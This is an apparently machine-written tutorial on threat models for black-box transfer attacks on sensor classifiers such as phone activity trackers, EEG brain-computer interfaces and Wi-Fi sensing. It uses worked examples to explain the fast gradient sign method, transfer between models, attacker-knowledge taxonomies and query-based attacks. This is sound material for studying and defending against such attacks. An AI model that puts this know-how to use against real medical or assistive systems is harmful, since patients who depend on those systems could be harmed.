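# Threat models for black-box transfer attacks on sensor-based machine learning

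## Sensor classifiers and adversarial examples

A sensor classifier is a machine learning model that assigns a label to a stream of physical measurements. It might classify a phone's accelerometer data as "walking" or "sitting", turn signals from scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) into wheelchair commands, or recognize a person's gestures from radar echoes or Wi-Fi signals. Small, deliberately computed changes to the measurements can make such a model output the wrong label. Attackers who cannot inspect the target model can often compute those changes on a model they built for the same task, then use them against the target. This is a transfer attack, and it is black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the target system. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and any claim that an attack works, or that a system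 withstands it, holds only under a particular threat model.

The harm a wrong label does depends on what the label is used for. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, point out that an EEG speller may be the only way for some patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis to communicate. An attack can also protect people when its target is surveillance software. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition*, disturb a router's own signals so that a device in the home cannot track what people are doing.

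### From acceleration to activity label

Human activity recognition, which uses sensor readings to identify what a person is doing, is a simple example of turning measurements into labels. In *A Public Domain Dataset for Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones*, Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2013) had 30 volunteers stand, sit, lie down, walk, and go up and down stairs with a phone at the waist. The phone's accelerometer recorded acceleration along three axes 50 times a second.

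A sensor reading taken during a walk first passes through filters that remove noise, including one that discards frequencies above 20 Hz. This filter removes little of the motion signal, since 99% of the energy in human body motion lies below 15 Hz. Another filter, with a cutoff at 0.3 Hz, separates the nearly constant pull of gravity from the body's movement.

A single reading carries little information about the activity, so the next stage cuts the stream into windows, fixed-length segments that each receive one label. Anguita and colleagues used 2.56-second windows, each overlapping the previous one by half. People walk at 90 to 130 steps a minute, and the team wanted each window to hold a full cycle of two steps, even for elderly or disabled people walking at half the average pace. At that pace, about 55 steps a minute, two steps take about 2.2 seconds. The window length also suits the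 fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that splits a signal into frequencies and runs best on powers of two, because 50 readings a second for 2.56 seconds make 128 time steps. With three axes, one accelerometer input is 128 × 3 = 384 numbers. Because of the overlap, the reading from the middle of the walk appears in two successive windows. The whole dataset has 10,299 windows, according to UCI's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), the page that distributes it.

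Sensor classifiers commonly label a window in one of two ways. Some classify features computed from the window, which are summary statistics such as the mean, the spread or the energy in a frequency band. Anguita and colleagues computed 561 features from the accelerometer and the gyroscope (a rotation sensor). Their support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between classes with as wide a margin as it can, labelled 96% of 2,947 test windows correctly. Two thirds of its 107 errors confused sitting with standing, which are hard to tell apart using a phone worn on a belt. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) ran transfer attacks on the same recordings but used 45 features from the accelerometer alone, and their neural network reached 82% accuracy. Other classifiers feed the raw window to a convolutional neural network, which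 learns the features and the classifier together.

Other sensors change the early steps of this chain more than the later ones. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) describes how a Wi-Fi receiver uses known symbols in each packet to estimate how the room altered the signal. This estimate, called channel state information (CSI), holds an amplitude and a phase for each pair of antennas in each narrow frequency band. The system then cleans the CSI, sometimes applies a transform that brings out motion, and passes the result to a neural network. An EEG system filters the signal over time and across electrodes before classifying it, and may send the label directly to an external device as a command.

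### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial example" to an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a classifier mislabels it. Write x for the original window, y for its true label, f for the classifier and δ for the change. The altered window x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if

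f(x′) ≠ y and D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where D measures the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define the term in this way and add that papers disagree on whether the classifier must have labelled x correctly in the first place.

D is usually one of three norms. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a budget of 0.1 lets all 384 numbers in a window change by up to 0.1 each. The l2 norm is Euclidean distance. The l0 norm counts how many numbers changed, regardless of how much each one changed. A budget means little until the norm is known, because the same change has a different size under each norm. For example, a change of 0.1 to every number in the window has an l∞ size of 0.1, an l2 size of about 1.96 and an l0 size of 384.

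A perturbation budget is kept small so that the change does not alter the true class. People can check this for images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed a change of 0.25 to pixels ranging from 0 to 1, arguing that people could still read the handwritten digits easily. Sah and Ghasemzadeh allowed a change of 0.5 to features scaled from −1 to 1, which is also a quarter of the range. Their choice is harder to defend because nobody can look at 45 summary statistics and tell whether they still describe walking. The scaling also sets the range by the most extreme values in the data, so a quarter of it may exceed the usual difference between two activities.

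Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-based budgets match real threats poorly. They still use these budgets because they are precise, and because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. For Wi-Fi, that inference looks doubtful, at least as a guide to how often attacks succeed. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested five model designs on four public datasets and found that attack success rates fell drastically when the changes had to obey the physics of radio signals.

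The size of a change to an input matters less than its direction. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of digits, which made them hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% right. Changes computed to mislead the classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a label t that the attacker chose beforehand, f(x′) = t. In an example from Wu and colleagues with classes A, B and C, an untargeted attack on a sample from class A succeeds if the output is B or C. Sah and Ghasemzadeh chose "sitting" as the target in their cross-model tests, so a walking window classified as "standing" counts as a success in the untargeted test but a failure in the targeted one. Biggio and Roli (2017)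 use different terms in *Wild Patterns*, reserving "targeted" for attacks on particular samples or users and calling the choice of a wrong class "error specificity".

### Computing the perturbation

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

J is the loss, which training reduces and which rises as the model's output moves away from the true label. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number increases. Taking the sign keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, so each number moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

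An example model with three inputs computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ from one scaled accelerometer reading and outputs "walking" if the score is positive and "sitting" otherwise. The reading (0.2, 0.1, −0.2) comes from someone walking, and its score is 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the model classifies it correctly. Under the standard logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the inputs is about (−0.90, 0.45, −0.23). The attack moves each input by ε = 0.1 in the direction of the gradient's sign, which produces (0.1, 0.2, −0.3). The new score is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.15 = −0.15, and the label flips to "sitting". Only two of the eight ways to move all three inputs by 0.1 flip the label.

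Random changes become much less effective than coordinated ones as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a linear model has 384 inputs with weights of equal magnitude m, and each input changes by ε. If all the changes push the score in the same direction, they shift it by 384εm. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically shift it by about √384εm, or 20εm. Goodfellow and colleagues used this effect to explain adversarial examples, arguing that neural networks behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up in the same way.

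A targeted attack instead changes the input to lower the loss for the target class t: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

The basic iterative method repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x₀ = x, xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y))}

Clip pulls every number back to within ε of its original value. Taking smaller steps gains nothing on the three-number model, because the gradient of a linear score never changes direction. On a nonlinear model the direction changes, and smaller steps can follow it. Sah and Ghasemzadeh used 50 steps of 0.01 under their budget of 0.5. Read literally, their printed formula takes the gradient at the clean input every time, so the 50 steps would add up to one large fast-gradient step. However, the two methods give different results in their experiments, so the software evidently recomputed the gradient at each step.

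The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) traces the iterative method to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which found that many adversarial images still fooled a classifier when fed to it through a phone camera. The survey also reports that perturbations from the single-step method survived the camera better than those from the iterative method, so finely tuned perturbations may be less effective after passing through a sensor.

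Three other algorithms recur in the wearable experiments. The momentum iterative method adds an accumulation of past gradients to the basic iterative method, which steadies the direction of the steps. The saliency-map attack calculates how strongly each input feature affects each output, then changes a small portion of the features that matter most. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, so its examples tend to lie just past the decision boundary of the model used to produce them.

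### Transfer

In their standard form, these methods all need a model's gradients or other internals. An attacker who cannot see the target model's internals can still use them by computing an adversarial example on another model, because such examples often transfer. In the running example, all three models label the original reading "walking". A second model with weights (1.5, −0.5, 0.5) gives the original reading a score of 0.15 and the altered reading (0.1, 0.2, −0.3) a score of −0.10, so the attack transfers. A third model with weights (1, 2, −0.5) gives the original a score of 0.5 and the altered reading 0.65. The attack fails here because two of the third model's weights have the opposite sign to the corresponding weights in the other models, so the change pushes the score further towards "walking".

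Models trained for the same task often end up with similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two simple classifiers trained on different subsets of the same handwritten 3s and 7s. For time series, *GENADA* (2026) states more generally that the success of a transfer attack depends on how well the loss landscapes of the surrogate and target models align.

Szegedy and colleagues first observed transfer in deep networks. They split 60,000 training images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained three networks, A, B and C. A and B were trained on the same half but had layers of different sizes, while C had the same layers as A but was trained on the other half. They then computed the smallest changes that made A mislabel every test image, tested B and C on the altered images, and repeated the test with larger changes.

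| Network tested | Error, smallest changes (about 0.06) | Error, enlarged changes (0.1) | Error, random noise (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (source of the changes) | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |
| B (other layers, same half) | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| C (same layers, other half) | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The effect in the first column is smaller than the result's fame suggests. C already mislabelled 2.1% of the unaltered test images, so the smallest changes added less than four percentage points. Enlarging the changes increased the error rate much more, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Transfer also depended on direction. The smallest changes computed on A fooled B 26.2% of the time, but those computed on B fooled A only 6.25% of the time.

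Biggio and Roli credit a different paper with first showing that attacks transfer between learning algorithms, and they trace research on fooling classifiers to work on spam filters in 2004, well before anyone tried it on deep networks.

Researchers currently use this technique on sensor systems. Kim and colleagues computed perturbations on their own recurrent network, trained a generator to imitate them in real time, and tested the generator's output on seven other activity classifiers. The accuracy of all seven fell to the level of random guessing.

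### The three parts of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Biggio and Roli use nearly the same division, and NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) includes all three in its classification of attacks.

The attacker's goal defines what counts as success: any wrong label, one chosen label, or perhaps one particular mistake. A malware author, for example, wants malicious files to pass as harmless but gains nothing from the reverse. Knowledge covers what the attacker has learned about the target, from everything (white-box) to almost nothing (black-box). Capability covers what the attacker can change and by how much. The Wi-Fi attack of Kim and colleagues illustrates all three. Their goal is to make the activity classifier output any wrong label. They assume no knowledge of its design, sampling rate or window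 length. They can alter only a short known sequence at the start of each packet the router sends, and they must not disrupt ordinary data traffic. In a live radio test, with the perturbation 4 decibels below the signal, more than half the attacks succeeded and 99.7% of packets still got through.

Without these three parts, a robustness figure has no meaning, because no experiment could refute it to both sides' satisfaction. Suppose a manufacturer reports that its activity tracker stays 90% accurate under attack. If the attacker may change anything, the claim is trivially false, because the attacker can replace a window of walking data with a recording of someone sitting. If the manufacturer never specified the attacker, it can dismiss every successful attack as out of scope. Carlini and colleagues apply the same standard to attackers. Breaking a defence with a kind of change it was never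 claimed to resist may be useful research, but it does not refute the original claim.

A stated threat model turns robustness into a defined quantity, for example the average worst-case loss within the budget:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Here L is the loss, and E is the average over inputs and their labels. The maximum is usually intractable to compute exactly for a neural network. An attack finds a bad input, but possibly not the worst one, so its success rate is a lower bound on the harm possible under that threat model. A transfer attack usually gives an even lower bound because it follows the gradients of a model other than the target, so resisting one is fairly weak evidence that the target is robust.

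Success rates are also hard to compare between studies. In the digit experiment, increasing the perturbation size alone from 0.06 to 0.1 raised network C's error from 5.9% to 43%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, concludes that success rates cannot be compared directly across threat models or objectives. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that testing one fixed perturbation against one fixed defence cannot show that a system is robust to an attacker who knows the defence.

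Adversaries also differ in when they act. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the training data, so the model is already faulty when training ends. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes only the inputs to a trained, running model. Sah and Ghasemzadeh consider only evasion in *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, the 2024 journal version of their wearable study, and all the transfer attacks discussed here are evasion attacks. Poisoning requires access to the training process, a different capability that needs its own threat model.

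## What the attacker knows about the target

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge of a target as a tuple, an ordered list, with four entries:

θ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, and X is the set of features the classifier takes as input. f is the learning algorithm, together with the objective it minimizes during training, and w is the set of parameters that training produces. In the phone experiment of Anguita and colleagues, D is the volunteers' labelled windows, X is the 561 features, f is a support vector machine, and w is the set of numbers that define the boundaries between activities. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), which Biggio and Roli co-wrote, uses the same four entries.

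A hat over an entry means the attacker has limited knowledge of it and works with an estimate. D̂ is a dataset the attacker collected, ideally from the same distribution as the real training data, and f̂ is an algorithm the attacker chose. Training f̂ on D̂ gives ŵ, the parameters of a source model. An attack can transfer even if these parameters don't resemble the target's, and the two models may have different numbers of parameters if their designs differ.

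Biggio and Roli define four settings by which entries carry a hat.

| Setting | Tuple | What the attacker knows exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (D, X, f, w) | Everything |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The features and the kind of algorithm |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The features |
| "Zero knowledge" (black-box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Nothing, but the target answers queries |

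An attacker with perfect knowledge computes gradients on the target itself and doesn't need transfer. Designers use this setting to estimate the most damage a less informed attacker could do. The surrogate-learner setting also covers attackers who know the algorithm but cannot easily compute an attack on it. For example, a random forest has no gradients to follow, so an attacker who knows the target is a random forest may still train a neural network as the source model.

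Biggio and Roli doubt that a "zero-knowledge" attacker really knows nothing about the target. The attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and therefore roughly what data it was trained on. The attacker also needs some idea of which changes to the input will affect the features. For example, adding code that never runs will not affect the output of a malware detector that analyzes programs as they run. Similarly, someone attacking an activity tracker knows at least that the model was trained on data from people moving around and that it responds to acceleration.

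### Queries, feedback and the attacker's own data

The tuple has no entry for queries, and a hat doesn't show how good an estimate is. D̂ could be a near-perfect copy of the training data or a poor match from another country and another device. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) addresses these omissions with a taxonomy. It sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, published from 2014 to 2023, along four axes.

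Threat models differ in query access, which is whether the attacker can try inputs on the target before sending the final one. A malware author who must get past a victim's scanner may have no way to test the malware against it beforehand. Where queries are possible, threat models also differ in how detailed the feedback is. The target may return only a label, confidence scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for every label. An activity classifier with six classes might return "walking", "walking, 0.7", or six scores.

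The other two axes describe the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with. Quality depends on whether the distribution of its inputs or labels overlaps with that of the target's training data not at all, partly or completely. Quantity is either enough or not enough to train a decent model. Suya and colleagues don't set that threshold, but they suggest it could be based on how close a source model comes to the target's accuracy.

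Pretrained models complicate the data axes because an attacker who downloads a model trained on data very similar to the target's gets much of the benefit of that data without having any of it. The taxonomy treats this as a sub-axis. If an attack uses only pretrained models, the taxonomy counts the attacker as having no data of their own and bases data quality on the downloaded model's training data.

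Three levels of data quality, two of data quantity and four kinds of access (no queries, or queries with one of three kinds of feedback) give 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no attacks for 12 of them, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's training data. Yet they call this situation "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario", because an attacker can usually gather a lot of somewhat similar data but can rarely sample from a private training distribution. Most research on query-free attacks has assumed complete overlap. This assumption probably makes transfer look easier than it is, since removing the overlap significantly reduced attack success in work that Suya and colleagues cite.

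An empty cell means that nobody had designed an attack for those conditions, although attacks from neighbouring cells could still be used there, perhaps badly. Suya and colleagues tried this on a target that returns a label and one confidence score, a case with only one earlier attack. Their adapted attack did better than the earlier one but mostly worse than an attack that used only the label. Giving the attacker extra knowledge in a threat model therefore does not guarantee that anyone knows how to exploit it.

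The survey covers only images, but attackers of sensor systems will often be in the cells it found empty. Public recordings are plentiful, and the UCI smartphone dataset alone is large enough to train a working classifier. But the maker of a commercial tracker probably trained it on its own recordings, taken from other people wearing a different device on another part of the body. The labels may also match only partly, for example if both datasets include walking but only one includes cycling. Sah and Ghasemzadeh allow for such a case in their threat model, where the attacker trains on a freely available dataset and the defender may have a proprietary one. Suya and colleagues warn that fields other than images may not have pretrained models, so attackers of sensor systems may get less help from them. If the maker trained the product on a public benchmark, however, the attacker can use exactly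 the same training data.

### Degrees of partial knowledge

An attacker may also know only part of an entry. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean et al., 2018) gives the example of a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data, and a mixture of known and secret features. The paper's FAIL model grades an attacker on four dimensions: Features, Algorithms, Instances and Leverage. The first three correspond roughly to X, to f and w, and to D. Leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify, so it belongs to capability rather than knowledge. The distinction matters because an attacker may be able to read a feature but not change it.

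For each dimension, Suciu and colleagues ask whether a paper specifies a limit on the attacker and whether its experiments test that limit. They found that earlier work had mostly varied the algorithm while leaving feature knowledge unexamined. Security companies, though, tend to hide their features rather than their algorithms.

They then measured how much less often an attack succeeds when the attacker has only partial knowledge of the target. The target was a small convolutional network that recognized 98.95% of handwritten digits correctly. They used the saliency-map method, a targeted attack, and made 100 attempts per test. With full knowledge of the target, 80% of attempts succeeded. The table gives results for attackers who lacked some of that knowledge, measured on both the attacker's own source model and the target.

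| What the attacker lacked | Success on the source model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A frame around each image, 32% of the pixels | 67% | 3% |
| A wider frame, 62% of the pixels | 86% | 7% |
| One hidden layer of the network | 99% | 10% |
| 30% of the training images | 93% | 18% |

Suciu and colleagues modeled an attacker who does not know the field of view of a self-driving car's camera by training the source model on cropped images of digits. They computed the perturbations on the cropped images, then restored the missing border before testing the target. The attack likely failed because the source model had learned a different internal representation from its narrower view. Misplaced perturbations do not explain the failure, because the researchers left them unchanged when restoring the border.

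An attacker without query access sees only the middle column and could easily believe that the attack works. The gap between the columns is large enough to trust, but the ranking of the rows is less certain because, with 100 attempts per row, 3% and 7% are practically the same result. The experiment also used a single attack on small images, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for sensors.

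### Incompatible meanings of "black-box"

The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box are meant to summarize what the attacker knows, but papers use them differently. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings its designer chose before training). A black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all", but may have query access, which NIST lists as a capability rather than as knowledge. Gray-box covers everything in between, and NIST refers to the FAIL model for classifying these cases. Gray-box threat models typically assume that the attacker has data with the same distribution as the training data and knows the feature representation. NIST considers feature knowledge important in fields such as healthcare, where a separate step often extracts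 features before training.

These definitions come from the March 2025 edition, which remains the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on November 9 that focuses on AI agents, and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft still classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows, according to NIST's abstract.

The usual definitions for brain signals come from *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (Zhang and Wu, 2019), a study of attacks on convolutional networks in brain-computer interfaces. A white-box attacker knows the target's architecture and parameters. A gray-box attacker knows neither but has the training data, for instance because the designer used a public database. A black-box attacker has none of this information and can only observe how the target responds to inputs, for example by buying a commercial headset and experimenting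 with it. Wu and colleagues later applied the same scheme to heart, muscle and other body signals, but there a gray-box attacker needs only part of the training data.

Other authors use "black-box" for attackers who never query the target. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) attacked language models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. Li's attacker has no access to the target's architecture, parameters or answers, but has a labelled public training set and knows which features the system extracts. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) also assume zero queries for the black-box attacks on image classifiers in *Defense That Attacks*, and treat query-based attacks as a different kind of black-box attack.

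The table compares what five of these works grant an attacker they call black-box.

| Work | Training data | Features | Algorithm and parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Estimated | Estimated | Estimated | Yes |
| Demontis and colleagues | Estimated | Known | Estimated | No |
| Zhang and Wu | Unknown | Not specified | Unknown | Yes |
| Sah and Ghasemzadeh | Unknown, but possibly the attacker's own public dataset | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
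| Li | Public labelled set | Known | Unknown | No |

Suppose an attacker knows which 45 features an activity classifier uses but cannot query it, and trains a neural network on similar recordings from other people. The tuple for this attacker is (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). Demontis and colleagues call this case black-box and describe it as the most realistic. Biggio and Roli call the same tuple gray-box, and NIST's definition also suggests that label. Zhang and Wu's scheme has no name for this attacker, who has neither the target's training data nor its responses. If the recordings were the target's training data, Zhang and Wu would call the attacker gray-box. Li's attacker is in that position whenever the target learned from the same public benchmark.

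A gray-box attacker has the training data and does not need the target's answers, while a black-box attacker has the answers but not the data. Zhang and Wu write that an attacker needs less information at each step from white-box to gray-box to black-box, but the last step replaces one kind of information with another. Which attacker is better off depends on how many queries the target allows and how closely the black-box attacker can imitate the training data.

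Sah and Ghasemzadeh define the black-box attacker as knowing nothing about the target beyond its responses to queries. But in their scenario, the defender may have trained on the same free dataset as the attacker. An attacker who happens to have the right dataset benefits from it, whether or not that counts as knowledge of the target. Comparing two black-box success rates therefore requires checking at least the training data, features and query access behind each.

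### What there is to know about a sensor

Demontis and colleagues take the feature set X as known, which for images means that the inputs are pixels. In a sensor system, a good deal happens between the physical event and the numbers that reach the classifier, and the attacker may not know any of it. For such systems it helps to split X into its parts and add the person wearing the device:

θ = (D, X, f, w, u), with X = (placement, device, sampling rate, window length, window start, filtering, scaling, features)

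Here u is the user whose signal the attacker alters, and D holds recordings from the volunteers in the training study. An attacker might know everything about those volunteers but nothing about u.

A sensor's position on the body affects its signal. Sah and Ghasemzadeh point out that people wear activity sensors as watches, clip them to clothes or shoes, or strap them around the chest. The readings differ so much between these positions that classifiers learn different mappings from readings to activities. A source model trained on waist data may have learned a pattern for walking that hardly appears in wrist data.

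The remaining parts of X can vary a lot within a single paper. Zhang and Wu attacked three EEG datasets, one of P300 brain responses to flashing images, one of responses to feedback about errors, and one of people imagining movements.

| | Flashing images | Error feedback | Imagined movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 32 | 56 | 22 |
| Sampling rate of the input | 256 Hz | 200 Hz | 128 Hz |
| Frequencies kept | 1–40 Hz | 1–40 Hz | 4–40 Hz |
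| Scaling | Subtract the mean, divide by 10, cut off at ±5 | Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | Standardize with a moving average |

The device, sampling rate and window length determine the shape of the input. For flashing images, the window lasts one second, so the classifier receives 32 electrodes × 256 samples = 8,192 numbers. For error feedback, the window lasts 1.3 seconds, and the input is 56 electrodes × 260 samples = 14,560 numbers. To apply a perturbation computed for one system to the other, the attacker must first resample it and decide which electrodes correspond.

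Filtering can remove a perturbation before it reaches the classifier. A 2 Hz perturbation passes the filter for flashing images, but the filter for imagined movement removes most of it. The phone system of Anguita and colleagues takes 50 readings a second, so a perturbation that switches between plus and minus at every reading oscillates at 25 Hz, and the system's 20 Hz noise filter would remove most of it. This matters only if the perturbation enters before the filter. Zhang and Wu insert theirs between preprocessing and the classifier, so the filter does not affect it.

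Scaling determines how much a given perturbation budget lets the attacker change the original signal. With a budget of 0.1 in scaled units, the attacker can change the flashing-image signal by 1 unit, because the system divides it by 10. For error feedback, the same budget allows a change of a tenth of a standard deviation. For imagined movement, the conversion depends on the recent signal, so the allowed change in original units varies during the recording. An attacker who guesses the scaling wrongly may make a change too weak to work or large enough to be noticed.

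Some of this knowledge stays valid longer than the rest. A manufacturer chooses the sampling rate, window length, filters and scaling once, so an attacker who buys one unit could perhaps work out these settings for every unit. The sensor's placement and the person using it vary from unit to unit. The point where each window starts may change whenever the device restarts.

How easily an attacker can learn when a window starts depends on how the system divides the sensor stream. Sah and Ghasemzadeh distinguish windows that follow changes of activity, windows triggered by events, and sliding windows, which start at fixed intervals and are the most common. In the flashing-image dataset, each window begins when an image appears, so an attacker who can see the screen knows the start. Sliding windows have no such visible cue, and two identical trackers switched on half a second apart will divide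 the same walk differently.

### A window that starts half a window later

Consider a classifier with windows of only four readings. It computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + x₄ and outputs "walking" if the score is positive and "sitting" otherwise. A person is walking, and the readings alternate between 0.1 and 0.3:

0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, …

The attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and every weight, so the source model is an exact copy of the target. The only thing missing is the window start. Assuming that windows begin at the first reading, the attacker finds a clean score of 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.25, which means "walking". To lower it with a budget of 0.1, the attacker moves each reading against the sign of its weight, by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1), and repeats this in every window. The altered stream is

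0, 0.4, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.2, …

On the source model the first window now scores 0 − 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.2, and the label flips to "sitting".

But the target starts its windows two readings later. Because the walk repeats every two readings, its clean window is the same as before and also scores 0.25. After the attack, its window contains 0, 0.2, 0, 0.4. The score is 0 − 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.2, so the output is still "walking". The perturbation lowered the score by 0.45 on the source model but by only 0.05 on the target, even though the two models are identical.

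| Window start | Clean score | Score after the attack | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading (source) | 0.25 | −0.2 | Sitting |
| Third reading (target) | 0.25 | 0.2 | Walking |

In longer windows, the effect of a late start depends on the frequency of the perturbation. For example, if a linear model for the phone system's 128-reading windows has weights that rise and fall in a regular wave with k cycles per window, the fast gradient sign method produces a perturbation that also has k cycles. Starting it half a window late (64 readings, or 1.28 seconds) shifts it by k/2 cycles. If k is even, the perturbation still lines up with the weights and the attack keeps its full strength, but if k is odd, its signs are all reversed and it raises the score by as much as it should have lowered it.

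Both cases occur at ordinary walking speeds, since four cycles per window correspond to about 94 steps a minute and five to about 117. Real classifiers combine many frequencies, so a half-window error would usually weaken an attack rather than cancel or reverse it exactly. The attack may lose less of its effect against a convolutional network than against this linear model, because the network applies the same filters throughout the window.

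Learning the exact start does not fully solve the problem when windows overlap by half, as the phone system's do, because every perturbed reading falls in the second half of one window and the first half of the next. If the four-reading target also overlapped its windows by half, the attack above would make its output alternate between "sitting" and "walking".

An attacker can allow for this, or for an unknown start, by choosing a perturbation that works reasonably well at several starts instead of perfectly at one. In the small example, the repeating change (−0.1, 0, −0.1, 0) lowers the score by 0.25 at both starts, a little over half the reduction from the aligned attack. Both scores fall to exactly zero, the borderline value that this classifier still labels "sitting".

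## What the attacker can learn by querying the target

Each query gives an attacker some information about where the target's boundary between classes lies. How much the attacker learns depends on how detailed the output is, how many queries the target accepts and whether the attacker can choose the inputs freely.

### Four levels of feedback

An attacker may have no query access, or may receive only a label, a label with the top few scores, or scores for every class. Scores can reveal a model's weights. For example, the three-number activity classifier from earlier computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ and gives the reading (0.2, 0.1, −0.2) a score of 0.2, which means "walking". If the attacker raises x₁ by 0.01 and sees the score rise to 0.22, the weight on x₁ must be 2. Two more queries reveal the other weights, and the attacker can then use the fast gradient sign method.

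If the target returns only labels, the output is "walking" both times. The attacker must adjust each number separately until the label changes, which happens after lowering x₁ by 0.1, raising x₂ by 0.2 or lowering x₃ by 0.4. Each weight's size is inversely proportional to the distance for its number, so the sizes are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 0.5. But measuring each distance precisely takes perhaps ten queries instead of one.

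In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured this difference on a network that classifies photographs. They tried to make the network output a randomly chosen label while changing each pixel value by at most 0.05.

| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
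| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Attacks now need far fewer queries than they once did. Suya and colleagues report that many untargeted attacks need fewer than 100 when the target returns all its scores. Label-only attacks also improved steadily from 2017 to 2022 in the *BlackboxBench* tests by Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023). *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) aims to reduce the number of queries used early in an attack, when the altered image is still far from the original.

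*ECG-ATK-GAN* (2021) used label-only attacks against ECG classifiers, and *SAFE* (2026) tested EEG classifiers with one label-only attack and one score-based attack. *SAFE* let these attacks change the input by up to 0.1 standard deviations, twice the limit for its white-box attacks, because they had less information.

The Wi-Fi attack of Kim and colleagues uses no queries. But an experiment can give an attacker feedback from the target that isn't listed in the threat model. *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026) compares its method with transfer attacks that run for up to 2,000 steps on a source model. Those attacks could check the target during the run and stop once they had fooled it, whereas the paper's own method checked it only at the end. An attacker who can't query the target would have to decide when to stop without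 this feedback.

### Refining one input or training a substitute

Some attackers use their queries to refine a single input. When all scores are available, Ilyas and colleagues estimate the target's gradient by making small random changes in opposite pairs and comparing the scores:

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

In the estimate, P is the target's score for the chosen label, each uᵢ is a random direction, σ is the size of the change and n is the number of pairs. The attacker takes a small step using the sign of the estimate, then repeats the process. When the target returns only labels, the attacker adds random noise to the input many times and uses the number of times the chosen label appears in place of the score. This is why the label-only attack needs so many queries.

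The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) starts from an input that the target already mislabels and moves it towards the original input while keeping the label wrong. It used an average of 1.2 million predictions per image on a large network. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the network's gradients, needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations.

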